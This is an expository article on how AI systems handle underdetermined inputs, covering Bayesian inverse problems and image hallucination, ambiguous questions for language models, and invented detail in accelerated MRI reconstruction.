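# One plausible answer or the range of answers: how AI systems handle underdetermined questions

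## What an underdetermined question is

A question is underdetermined when its input is consistent with more than one answer. The input may be a sentence typed into a chatbot, a blurred photograph or the raw signal of a medical scanner. AI systems usually produce one fluent sentence or one sharp image, which looks much the same whether the input allowed one answer or many. Imaging researchers treat such questions as part of the theory of inverse problems. For language, *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) set a task that many later studies build on, which is to find every plausible answer to a question and write an unambiguous version of the question for each answer.

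Two small examples, one from each field, are enough to introduce the basic terms.

### Two fine pixels under one coarse pixel

One pixel on a coarse camera covers the area of two pixels on a finer camera and records their average brightness. If the reading is 5, the two fine values could be 5 and 5, 2 and 8, or 8 and 2. If brightness comes in whole numbers from 0 to 10, eleven pairs average to 5, and the reading alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. Recovering the fine picture from the coarse one is called super-resolution, and any image computed from incomplete or degraded measurements is called a reconstruction.

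The rule "average the two fine values" is the forward model, which makes it easy to calculate the measurement that a particular true image would produce. Recovering the image from the measurement is the inverse problem. *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger, 2026) lists the usual difficulties: there may be no solution, there may be several (as with the coarse pixel), or a slight change in the data may change the solution greatly.

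The feasible set is all the realistic images that could have produced the measurement. The values −3 and 13 also average 5, but they are excluded because no camera records negative brightness. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a method for sharpening pictures of faces, requires a candidate to look like a real face and to shrink back to the coarse input. It produced visibly different faces that all shrink to the same coarse picture, and Menon and colleagues note that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the enlargement factor. A face sharpened from a few pixels may therefore belong to the wrong person.

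Measurement error makes the set even larger. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) includes an image in the feasible set if some admissible error would turn its measurement into the one observed. If the coarse pixel can be off by up to half a unit, every pair that averages between 4.5 and 5.5 qualifies, and the set grows from 11 pairs to 31.

The feasible set does not rank its members. For that one needs a prior, meaning what one assumes or has learned about likely answers before seeing the input. Bayes' formula combines the prior with the measurement:

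P(pair | reading) = P(reading | pair) × P(pair) / P(reading)

The result is the posterior distribution, the probability of each possible answer given the input. In a simplified example, the camera is noiseless and only three of the eleven pairs ever occur. In photographs of smooth scenes, 3% of all neighbouring pairs are (5,5), 1% are (2,8) and 1% are (8,2). Printed text has more hard edges, so its shares are 1%, 2% and 2%. In both cases a reading of 5 has a probability of 5%, and dividing each share by that 5% gives the posterior.

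| Fine pair | Prior, smooth scenes | Posterior, smooth scenes | Prior, printed text | Posterior, printed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 3% | 60% | 1% | 20% |
| (2,8) | 1% | 20% | 2% | 40% |
| (8,2) | 1% | 20% | 2% | 40% |

Both halves of the table have the same measurement and the same feasible set. The measurement only rules pairs out, and any preference among the three that remain comes entirely from the prior. This is why the pictures an imaging system learned from matter so much.

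Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger treat the posterior distribution as the solution of the inverse problem, from which one may then extract a single estimate, such as its average. *Tomography for Plasma Imaging* (2025) similarly describes the Bayesian result as all the possible answers together with their relative credibility.

A posterior sample is one answer drawn at random according to the posterior distribution. For a smooth scene in the table, a hundred samples would contain about sixty flat pairs and about twenty of each edge. Two samples of a full-sized image hardly ever agree in every pixel, so it makes more sense to look for modes, which are clusters of similar answers that each hold a notable share of the probability. For example, all the versions of a scan with a small lesion might form one mode, and all the versions without it another. If the true pair is (5,5) and a system outputs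 (2,8), the edge between the two pixels is invented detail, often called a hallucination, even though it is realistic and agrees with the measurement.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the answers turn out true. If a system gives the flat pair a 60% probability for a set of coarse pixels, about 60% of those pixels should be flat. A system that applied the smooth-scene prior to a page of print would do the arithmetic correctly but be miscalibrated, because only 20% of the pixels it rated 60% likely to be flat would be flat.

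More measurements can settle an underdetermined question, as a prior can, and with less risk. A sensor that adds neighbouring pixels two at a time reads 10 and 12 over a row of three fine pixels with values 2, 8 and 4, but it reads the same over the row 5, 5, 7. A sensor that adds three at a time reads 14 over the first row and 17 over the second, and subtracting 12 from 14 gives the first pixel, 2. Fu, Litterio and colleagues (2026) generalise this subtraction in *Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors*. Two-dimensional images need three pixel sizes, no two of which share a common factor. Using pixels 17, 18 and 19 times as wide as those of a reference sensor, and many slightly shifted exposures at each size, they recovered the fine structure that the reference sensor recorded.

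### The snake in The Jungle Book

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for Disney's 1967 animated film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 remake. Each film gives one reading of the question, a way of understanding it that leads to its own answer. The set of readings has no clear limit, because it is a matter of judgement whether other versions count as "The Jungle Book", such as a 1989 Japanese animated series in which Keaton Yamada voiced the snake.

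A question can have several readings for many reasons. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists a missing year or country, a name that several people share, several versions of one work, and an unclear level of detail ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent or a single battle). Some ambiguities become apparent only when one looks up the answer. For "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?", Min and colleagues point to two dates in November 2001, one for the London premiere and one for the general release.

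They found more than one answer for over half of the questions in their development and test sets, which come from real Google searches. That figure is probably too high. When Tang and colleagues rechecked some of the questions by hand, they rejected several that the data set treats as ambiguous. One was "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which the annotators had given several answers by adding different years to the question. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter test to 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, counting only requests that left out something without which a good answer is difficult. An automatic classifier placed more than 23% of the requests in this group, so underdetermined questions are common even by the stricter test.

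Some readings of a question are more probable than others. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, which could be about Canadian or Australian money but is more likely about American money. The paper also distinguishes readings from answers. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the two readings can lead to different answers to the next question. Tang and colleagues merge readings that share an answer, which makes the count simpler but hides cases like this one.

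### One truth or several

The coarse pixel comes from one true pair. If that pair was (2,8), then (5,5) is false, however well it fits. Similarly, if a radiologist gets all the candidate images, only one of them is true. In the film question, by contrast, Holloway and Johansson are both correct answers, and the missing information is which one the user meant.

These two kinds of question need different remedies. A user can say in a word which film they mean, but a patient can't tell the scanner which pixels were bright, so choosing between possible scans takes another measurement or outside evidence. Listing the possible answers also helps more with the film question. Min and colleagues prefer a list to a clarifying question because it gives the user a complete answer at once. A list of possible scans shows the doctor the uncertainty but doesn't resolve it.

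The contrast is weaker when we consider what the user wanted. Herlihy and colleagues treat the user's goal as a hidden quantity that the request only partly reveals, so a chatbot faces a probability distribution over goals, much as a scanner's software faces one over images. On this view, a true sentence about the wrong film is a failure. This fits users who have a particular film in mind better than users who have never heard that there are two. People who type a question into a search engine are often in the second group, since they do not yet know the answer. Users in that group have no particular film in mind for the system to discover, and learning that there are two is part of the answer.

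### Ambiguity and ignorance

Ambiguity is uncertainty that comes from the question or input and that only more input can remove. Ignorance is uncertainty that comes from what the model does not know about a fully specified question. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 Disney film?" is not ambiguous, but a small language model may still not know the answer. Without the year, a model that knows the casts of both films may be unable to tell which one the user means. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes the general point that a model can know the answer and still produce several valid responses because the question is ambiguous.

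Nahum and colleagues match the technical terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to ambiguity and ignorance. The match is loose, because *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that additional information cannot reduce, as in the toss of a fair coin. The film question stops being ambiguous as soon as the user adds "1967".

The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Nahum and colleagues recommend asking for clarification or abstaining when the input is ambiguous, and hedging, using tools or improving the model when knowledge is missing. Consistent with this, Su and Cardie found that giving ten language models relevant Wikipedia passages along with each question raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. One reason they suggest for the smaller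 gain is that documents can provide missing facts but not the asker's intent.

Imaging also has both kinds of uncertainty. The coarse pixel is ambiguous for any software. Software trained on too few pictures of printed text also has a poor prior, and that part of its uncertainty is ignorance.

### The possible responses

A system that receives an underdetermined question can do roughly five things.

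| Response | The film question | The coarse pixel |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | "Sterling Holloway." | The pair (5,5) |
| One answer with stated doubt | "Probably Sterling Holloway, if you mean the 1967 film." | The pair (5,5), with a probability of 60% |
| A set of answers | "Sterling Holloway in 1967, Scarlett Johansson in 2016." | All three pairs, with their probabilities |
| A clarifying question | "Which film do you mean?" | A request for another measurement |
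| Declining to answer | "I cannot tell from the question." | No fine image at all |

A system asks a clarifying question to find out which reading the user meant. Studies make the other distinctions differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. Herlihy and colleagues separate up to three questions ("clarify") from a longer series ("interrogate"), and use "hedge" for a reply with many answers that each depend on some unknown factor. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI agents that write research reports, has a class for replies that state an assumption and then proceed on it. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back from answering when they should, counts a reply to an ambiguous question as an abstention if it acknowledges the ambiguity, even if it then answers every reading. A model can therefore have a high abstention rate on this test without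 refusing often.

The number of readings also limits the choice of reply. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) provides reference replies for chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. If a question has two or three readings, the chatbot gives a short answer for each. If it has four to eight, the chatbot just lists them, and if it has more, the chatbot asks what the user has in mind. All of these replies end by asking the user for more information. In this scheme, "I don't know" is the right reply only when the documents contain no answer, which is a case of ignorance.

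### What the question admits and what a model knows

The ambiguity discussed so far is a property of the question. Tang and colleagues call this world ambiguity, the number of correct answers that a question admits. They distinguish it from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model knows. In their tests on factual questions, a model counts as knowing an answer if it gives that answer in at least nine of ten attempts once the question spells out the reading. Their simplified version of the film question has a world ambiguity of two. A model that has learned about both films also has a model ambiguity of two, but one that has learned only about the remake has a model ambiguity of one.

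They derive from this the rule that a model should abstain if it knows no valid answer, give the answer if it knows only one, and ask for clarification if it knows several. They also derive a method, CircleClar, for estimating which answers a model knows.

The first and last parts of the rule are sensible, but the middle part is doubtful. A model that can answer only for the remake will reply "Scarlett Johansson" without qualification, and a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name with no warning. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings that a model can recognise but cannot answer. For example, a model may be able to identify the 1967 animated Jungle Book as a possible reading without being able to name its cast. That is enough for it to check which film the user means, or at least to add "in the 2016 film" to its reply.

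## What a single output can and cannot show

A system that returns one image or one sentence reduces the posterior distribution to a single answer. That answer can be the average of all possible answers weighted by their probabilities, the most probable answer, or one sample drawn from the posterior. Each choice has advantages, but none is best by every standard.

### The average, the most probable answer and the sample

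Suppose a scan leaves a posterior probability of 0.3 that a small bright spot is present. If 1 stands for a spot and 0 for no spot, the average is 0.3, which would appear as a faint grey spot. The most probable answer is 0, and a posterior sample has a 30% chance of being 1.

The usual score for such outputs is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between output and truth. The average answer, 0.3, is off by 0.7 when there is a spot and by 0.3 when there is none, so its error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The answer 0 is off by 1 when there is a spot, so its error is 0.30. A sample is off by 1 if it shows a spot when there is none or misses one that is there. Each mistake has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the sample's error is 0.42.

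| Single output | Value | Mean squared error | Chance of not being exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3 | 0.21 | 100% |
| Most probable answer | 0 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Posterior sample | 0 or 1 | 0.42 | 42% |

Among a hundred scans like this one, about thirty contain a spot. The average shows the same faint grey in all of them. The most probable answer shows no spot, so it misses all thirty. Drawing one sample per scan produces about thirty spots, the right number, but only about nine are in scans that really have one. The other twenty-one are invented, and twenty-one real spots are missing.

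For any posterior distribution, the average has the lowest mean squared error, and the most probable answer is the most likely to be exactly right (it has the lowest expected 0-1 loss). A sample does worse on both measures, but a large collection of samples has the same statistics as a collection of true images, including the right share of spots.

The average of several sharp images is usually blurred because their edges lie in different places. Colours blend in the same way. Friedman and Weiss (2021), in *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors*, start from artificial pictures of coloured shoes, turn one of them grey and add noise. The average over all possible colourings is a grey shoe. Four posterior samples show realistic-looking shoes in four different colours, but the choice of colour is arbitrary.

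The most probable answer avoids this blending and often looks like a typical image, but it can represent the possibilities poorly. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) mixed 54,000 pictures of handwritten digits with 5,400 blank pictures, added noise to random draws from the mixture and then restored them. As the noise grew, the most probable answer was blank more and more often, although ten out of eleven originals contained a digit. The blank picture had a prior probability of 1 in 11, while each digit picture had only 1 in 59,400. Under heavy noise, thousands of digit pictures remain possible and split the probability among themselves, so the blank picture can be more probable than any one of them even when the original was probably a digit.

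Sentences can't be averaged, so a language model that gives one answer must either choose one or draw one at random. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the people who ask who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book mean the 1967 film and 30% mean the remake. A model that always answers "Sterling Holloway" gives the wrong answer to everyone who means the remake, or 30% of askers. A model that draws its answer in proportion to these shares is wrong for 42% of askers, for the same reason as in the table.

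### Why a sample has twice the minimum error

The sample's error of 0.42 is exactly twice the average's 0.21, and the same factor holds for every posterior distribution with a finite spread. Let X be the true image, m the posterior average and Z any output that the system computes from the input. Write E for the expected value given the input, and ‖·‖² for the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. Then

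E‖X − Z‖² = E‖X − m‖² + E‖Z − m‖²

Expanding the square on the left also produces the term −2E[(X − m)·(Z − m)], which is zero because, once the input is fixed, any random choice the system makes is independent of the truth and X − m averages to zero.

The first term on the right is the minimum error, which no output can avoid. The second is the penalty for departing from the average. A posterior sample has the same distribution as the truth, so it has the same expected squared distance from m. The penalty therefore equals the minimum error, and the total is twice the minimum. This is true for each input, so it is also true on average over all inputs. Blau and Michaeli prove the same result in a slightly different way.

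The error of the most probable answer has no such ceiling. For the coarse pixel in printed text, the flat pair (5,5) had a probability of 20% and the edges (2,8) and (8,2) had 40% each. The average is (5,5), which is the least probable of the three pairs but has an expected squared error of only 14.4 over the two pixels. A random sample has an expected error of 28.8. Always answering (2,8), one of the two most probable pairs, raises it to 32.4 because that answer is far off when the edge runs the other way.

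Imaging researchers often report accuracy in decibels, on a scale where doubling the squared error lowers the score by about 3. Friedman and Weiss compared methods for removing noise from a standard set of test photographs. At the middle of three noise levels, their samples scored 29.5 decibels, the most probable images under the same prior scored 30.8, and a leading neural network scored 31.6. On an automatic measure of how far an image departs from natural statistics, where lower is better, the samples did best at 2.9, followed by the most probable images at 3.2 and the network at 3.5. These differences are small compared with the variation between photographs, and undamaged photographs scored 3.1, worse than the samples, so the measure is only a rough guide to realism. The prior covered only patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so the samples did not come from the true posterior, and the exact factor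 of two need not appear.

### The tradeoff between accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli define realism through a guessing game. An observer sees one picture, equally likely to be a real image or a system's output, and guesses which it is. Realism is perfect if even an ideal observer can do no better than chance. This happens when the outputs, taken as a whole, have the same distribution as real images.

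If every input is like the scan with the possible spot, the observer recognises the average every time, since no real image has a spot of brightness 0.3. The observer's best strategy against the most probable answer is to call every picture with a spot real and every picture without one an output. This is right for all the outputs and 30% of the real images, or 65% of the time. The observer is right 50% of the time against posterior samples. In this example, ranking the three outputs by realism gives the reverse of ranking them by squared error.

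The best realism any method can reach never improves as the permitted error shrinks, because a stricter limit on error leaves fewer methods to choose from. A better error measure does not remove the problem. Blau and Michaeli prove that an error measure with a unique best output cannot guarantee realism. Even if its best outputs are realistic for one task, some arbitrarily small change to the mixture of images and inputs makes them unrealistic.

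For most common measures of realism, the tradeoff is also most severe at its two ends. A method close to the minimum error must give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate, and one that is nearly realistic must accept much more error for a little more realism.

The tradeoff applies only near the limit of what is possible, so a poor method can improve in both accuracy and realism. Blau and Michaeli tested 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold, and none had both the lowest error and the best realism. The most realistic ones had nearly twice the mean squared error of the most accurate ones.

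### What perfect realism must cost

Posterior sampling achieves perfect realism at twice the minimum error. Other methods may achieve it with less error, because realism in the guessing game depends only on the outputs as a whole. A method can match the overall statistics of real images without drawing from the posterior distribution for each input.

In a simple example, a pixel's brightness varies around its mean and a camera adds noise, both following a bell curve with a variance of 1. If y is the measured deviation from the mean, the posterior average is y/2. Its mean squared error is 0.5, but its outputs also have a variance of only 0.5, so the picture has too little contrast. Dividing y by √2 instead restores the variance to 1 and gives the outputs exactly the distribution of real brightness values, but raises the error to 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A posterior sample also matches that distribution,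 but its error is 1.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, give the exact price. They measure the distance between two collections of images by pairing each image in one with an image in the other so that the mean squared difference is as small as possible, and then taking the square root. Let D* be the minimum error and P* the distance between real images and posterior averages. The lowest error that a method can have at a distance P from real images is

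D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P between 0 and P*

Perfect realism means P = 0, so the mean squared error is D* + P*². This is never more than 2D*, because P*² is at most D*. P*² is the smallest mean squared difference over all ways of pairing posterior averages with true images, and pairing each average with the image it estimates gives a difference of D*. In the noisy pixel example, P* is about 0.29, so perfect realism adds only about 0.09 to the error of 0.5.

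The full doubling is unavoidable if the input determines part of the image exactly and the best guess about the rest never changes. This is true of the possible spot. It is also true of the coarse pixel if edges in the two directions are equally common, because the reading fixes the sum of the two fine values and the best guess for their difference is always zero. Freirich and colleagues expect most practical problems to be less extreme, so that a realistic method can usually have a lower error than posterior sampling.

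This conclusion changes if the method must also be consistent, meaning that the forward model turns each output back into the measurement it came from. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* that, when measurements have no noise, only a posterior sampler is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent. With a consistent method, the outputs for a given measurement are exactly the outputs that the forward model maps to that measurement. Real images that map to it follow the posterior distribution. If the outputs as a whole have the same distribution as real images, the outputs for this measurement must therefore follow the posterior distribution too. So for noiseless problems, a method that is perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent has exactly twice the minimum error.

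It also follows that a consistent system that always returns the same image for the same input cannot be perfectly realistic, unless the input leaves only one possibility. It can come close, but only by becoming sensitive to small changes in the input, as Ohayon and colleagues illustrate with a point in a disc. The system receives only the point's horizontal position and has to supply the height. A fixed rule gives one height for each position, so its outputs lie on a curve. If the curve zigzags steeply enough, a thousand outputs look almost like random points from the whole disc, but a tiny shift in the input can then change the height greatly. A gentle curve is stable but leaves most of the disc empty.

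The same pattern appears in networks that fill in missing parts of face photographs. Training a deterministic network to resist small changes in its input made its faces less realistic, while the same training hardly affected the realism of a network that used random draws. A sharp detail that reappears on every run may depend on input changes too small to see. Repeating the run on the same input does not test for this.

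A system can also settle between the two ends of the tradeoff. Freirich and colleagues show that blending the average with the most accurate of the perfectly realistic outputs gives the lowest possible error at every level of realism in between. A half-and-half blend halves the distance from real images and adds only a quarter of the extra error that full realism would add. For the possible spot, it turns 0 and 1 into 0.15 and 0.65, with an error of about 0.26. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) and *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) build on the same formula. Blending changes how the output looks but adds no information about the other possible answers.

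### Why perfect realism doubles uncertainty

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect realism requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty of the problem, whereas the squared error need not exceed twice its minimum. This result and the previous one use different definitions of realism and different measures of what is lost to achieve it, so they only seem to contradict each other.

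In Blau and Michaeli's definition, the observer sees only the output. Cohen and colleagues let the observer see the input as well, so the outputs have to match the posterior distribution for each input. This rules out the method that divides y by √2, because it always returns the same value for a given input. Only posterior sampling is perfectly realistic in this stricter sense.

Entropy power is the measure of uncertainty here. Entropy describes how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and for a single number, entropy power is the variance of the bell curve with the same entropy. The inherent uncertainty is the entropy power of the true image given the input. A method's uncertainty is the entropy power of its error, the difference between its output and the true image, given the input.

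For a posterior sampler, this error is the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. By the entropy power inequality, the entropy power of a sum or difference of independent quantities is at least the sum of their separate entropy powers. The error's entropy power is therefore at least twice the inherent uncertainty, and exactly twice for bell curves. In the noisy pixel example, the posterior variance is 0.5 and the sample's error has a variance of 1.

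The theorem assumes quantities that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover a spot that is either present or absent. Cohen and colleagues also tested methods for enlarging photographs and filling in missing regions, and none combined low uncertainty with high realism. These comparisons mostly used an upper bound on entropy, because entropy itself is hard to estimate for whole images.

They treat greater uncertainty as a greater tendency to hallucinate, but the measure does not support so direct a link. Shifting a distribution leaves its entropy unchanged, and any method that always returns the same image for the same input has the lowest possible uncertainty, even if it adds a tumour to every scan. A low score is therefore no reason to trust a sharp image. The doubling measures the extra randomness that sampling adds to the error, not the number of invented details.

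### How large an invented detail can be

A more direct approach is to bound how far an output can be from the truth. Iagaru and colleagues use the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two images that could have produced the measurement. The truth and any realistic output consistent with the measurement both belong to this set, so they can be no further apart than its diameter. This limits the size of an invented detail in such an output, whatever method produced it.

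In the simplified coarse pixel example, only the pairs (5,5), (2,8) and (8,2) occur. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their two brightness differences. The pairs (2,8) and (8,2) are furthest apart, so the diameter is 6, and no consistent and realistic output can be off by more than 6 at either pixel.

The worst possible error also has a lower limit. If two feasible images are 6 apart, no output can be closer than 3 to both. The pair (5,5) achieves this minimum because it is 3 from each edge. Always returning (2,8) risks an error of 6.

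The same reasoning shows why methods with overly concentrated outputs must invent details. Iagaru and colleagues say that a method invents a detail of size η when its outputs include a realistic but false image, all the outputs lie within η of that image, and at least one output is η or more away from the truth. Suppose that all the outputs for one measurement are consistent and realistic and lie within η of each other, where η is less than half the diameter of the feasible set. For any one of these outputs, some feasible image lies at least half the diameter away, and if that image is the truth, the method has invented a detail of size η. A single output has no spread, so the condition holds whenever the feasible set contains more than one image. Iagaru and colleagues prove a similar result for methods that are too stable, meaning that no admissible noise moves the output by more than η.

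"Must" here applies to at least one possible truth, which may not be the actual one. A system that always returns (2,8) invents nothing when the pair is (2,8). The diameter also ignores probability. If (8,2) occurred once in a million pictures, the diameter would still be 6, although a user could reasonably disregard that pair. A system that draws varied samples doesn't meet the theorem's condition, but any one of its samples can still be false.

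These results assume that the noise adds to the measurement and stays below a known limit, and that the outputs are realistic and consistent. Software can check consistency if the forward model is known, but no general test can guarantee realism. The chosen distance must also capture the details that matter, because a small lesion barely changes an average over a whole scan. A blurred average often falls outside the theorem because it is not realistic. Its worst error is still at least half the diameter, but it appears as missing sharpness rather than a false feature.

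Calculating the diameter requires knowing every realistic image, which is rarely possible. Iagaru and colleagues instead search a data set for pairs of images that could have produced the same measurement. The largest distance they find between two such images cannot exceed the true diameter, so the worst error is at least half that distance. Inventions larger than the full distance could still occur.

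The search also needs enough suitable data. It found no usable pairs among more than 16,500 brain scan slices, but it worked on over 160,000 small patches of satellite pictures. On those patches, the first output of a generative model often had a worst error close to half the estimated diameter. Iagaru and colleagues take this as a sign that the model returned something near the middle of the feasible set rather than a sharp guess.

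### When one answer is enough

One answer is enough when a single possibility has nearly all the probability. If the probability of the spot were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the average would be 0.01, the most probable answer would be 0, and 99% of samples would be 0. The errors of the average, the most probable answer and a sample would be about 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 respectively, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

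Iagaru and colleagues give an example with shrunken pictures of handwritten digits. No two digits in their data had the same small version, so without noise each small picture matched only one original. A network trained without noise restored the first hundred test digits without inventing anything. Networks trained with noise invented details, and more noise led to more invented details.

An image can also be reliable in one detail and ambiguous in another. When Iagaru and colleagues tried to remove a group of houses from the satellite pictures without changing the coarse measurement, they could only blur the houses. This left an unrealistic picture, so any realistic and consistent method has to show something similar there. But they could change whether some buildings looked intact without affecting the measurement, so no method could determine the buildings' condition from that measurement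 alone. A user who only wants to know whether there are houses can therefore rely on one image.

A single answer is also enough when every plausible possibility leads to the same action. Someone who needs only the total brightness of the two fine pixels gets the same result from (5,5), (2,8) and (8,2). One recommendation may be enough even when the best action differs between possibilities. Suppose that missing a spot is ten times as bad as doing an unnecessary follow-up test. The test is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a spot is above 1 in 11, so "Do the test" is an adequate single answer at both 0.3 and 0.9. The most probable image would be a bad single answer at 0.3, because it shows no spot and would make the test seem unnecessary.

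Finally, the user may want only a pleasing picture. Blau and Michaeli note that medical imaging may require low error, while realism may matter more in other applications. Someone enlarging a holiday photograph for the wall may not care whether every leaf is in the right place, and one sharp version serves that purpose better than a blurred average or a set of alternatives. The invented detail becomes a problem if somebody later uses the picture to identify a person in it.

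## Invented detail in medical scans and enhanced photographs

Medical scans and photographs may now contain detail that software added. Hospitals use such software to shorten scans, and members of the public use chatbots to sharpen news photos. Radiologists read the scans as records of a patient's body, and people looking for a suspect read the photos as records of a face.

### Why a faster MRI scan leaves gaps

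A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the strength of patterns of different fineness and direction in the image, from broad shading to thin stripes, and software combines these patterns into a picture. The scanner collects the data line by line at a fixed rate, so the main way to shorten a scan is to skip lines. A scan with fourfold acceleration collects a quarter of the lines.

Skipping lines can make the image underdetermined. The pixel rows 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, 3, 1, 3 have the same average and differ only in the finest alternating pattern, so a scan that skips this pattern gets the same data from both. Several receiver coils around the body supply only some of the missing information.

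Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, explain that some of the best networks alternate between two steps. One step adjusts the image to agree more closely with the measured lines. The other, which acts as the prior, removes noise and streaks in a way learned from earlier scans. An image can therefore agree with every measured line and still show a blood vessel that the patient does not have.

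Hospitals accept this risk because speed matters to patients. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (2025) includes greater comfort, shorter waiting lists, lower costs and less blurring from movement among the advantages of faster scans. UCLA Health (2025), in a promotional account of its own clinics, says waiting times fell to about a quarter of their previous length after it introduced the software.

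### False vessels and erased lesions in the fastMRI challenge

In 2020, researchers from Facebook and New York University ran a public competition to test how well such networks reconstruct brain scans. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up and the errors. The organisers started with 7,299 complete scans and withheld the full data for 894 of them. For these, entrants received only a quarter of the lines (fourfold acceleration) or an eighth (eightfold acceleration) and had to reconstruct the images. Eight groups submitted 19 entries across three tracks: fourfold, eightfold, and fourfold on scanners from manufacturers that the training data did not cover.

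Three finalists in each track were chosen using an automatic score. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on 18 cases by how well each reconstruction showed the disease or injury, using the complete scan as a reference.

The radiologists found false structures in the reconstructed brain scans. One fourfold reconstruction contained a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An eightfold reconstruction blurred the edge of a mass and added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. A third showed a false fold in the brain's surface, or perhaps a false vessel. Some networks instead turned an abnormality into a normal-looking fold or vessel. This may be more dangerous, because a radiologist has no reason to re-examine a scan that looks normal.

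These images had high scores on the structural similarity index (SSIM), the automatic measure the organisers used. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in many small windows and averages the results. A score of 1 means the images are identical. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has about 100,000 windows. If a false vessel lowers the score of 200 windows from 1 to 0, the average falls by only 0.002. The winner of the fourfold track averaged 0.964 and the runner-up 0.960, so an error of this size would not have changed their order.

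A harmless difference can also lower SSIM sharply. One team set the image values in the air around the head to almost zero, while the reference images contain faint noise there. This lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, although the air has no medical meaning.

The score was still useful for comparing whole methods. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best average ranking from the radiologists. In the fourfold and eightfold tracks, the second and third finalists had nearly equal scores, and the radiologists reversed their order. A clear lead in SSIM is therefore decent evidence that one method is better than another, but a high score does not establish that any particular image is free of invented detail. When the challenge ended, Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic way to establish that.

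At fourfold acceleration, the radiologists sometimes had trouble telling the three finalists apart. At eightfold, several said that none of the images would be acceptable. They had the complete scan available when they made these judgements, which a doctor in a hospital would not. The challenge shows that experts can recognise invented detail when they can compare it with the truth, but not how much of it they would catch in a reconstruction on its own.

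Iagaru and colleagues later used scans from the same public collection to show how a lesion can disappear. They pasted a cyst into a brain image so that the data from an eightfold accelerated scan hardly changed. A standard network then returned almost the same picture as before, without the cyst. It also missed blood vessels they had added. If a patient really had that cyst, the doctor would not see it on the scan. A mass they tried to insert was harder to hide because it left a clear trace in the measured data. The experiment simulated a scanner with a single coil, and a clinical scanner with many coils would probably leave fewer details invisible.

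### Deep Resolve Boost

Accelerated reconstruction has since become a commercial product. Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve Boost* describes a network that turns raw scanner data into an image and offers three levels of noise removal. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared standard brain scans with accelerated ones made using this software, and Iagaru and colleagues quote the study's main results.

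Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases and matched or exceeded the standard scan's in 95.7% of sequences. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The software also showed the outlines of some important regions less well, including the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum.

The 84.8% is a share of sequences. A sequence is one series of images taken with particular settings, and an examination usually includes several. An artifact is anything in the image that does not correspond to the body, including streaks and ripples as well as false lesions. The figure therefore does not measure how many patients appeared to have a disease they did not have, or how many diagnoses would have changed. Iagaru and colleagues cite it as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, which is a somewhat stronger claim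 than the count supports. The accelerated scans also collected less data than the standard ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the shorter scan.

If both percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 80.5% of them looked as good as the standard scan or better and also contained a new artifact. In two patients, the accelerated images were slightly better overall and less noisy, but they had new spots in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. As with the coarse pixel, further measurements settled the question. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional ones, confirmed that there were no lesions there.

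Noise removal can also hide the places where an image is least reliable. In a user guide, Siemens Healthineers compares its Deep Resolve software with an older reconstruction method. With the older method, faster scans have visible clouds of noise where the data are weak, a sign to the reader that those regions are less reliable. Deep Resolve removes the noise, so these regions are no longer obvious, although they may have lost detail to blurring.

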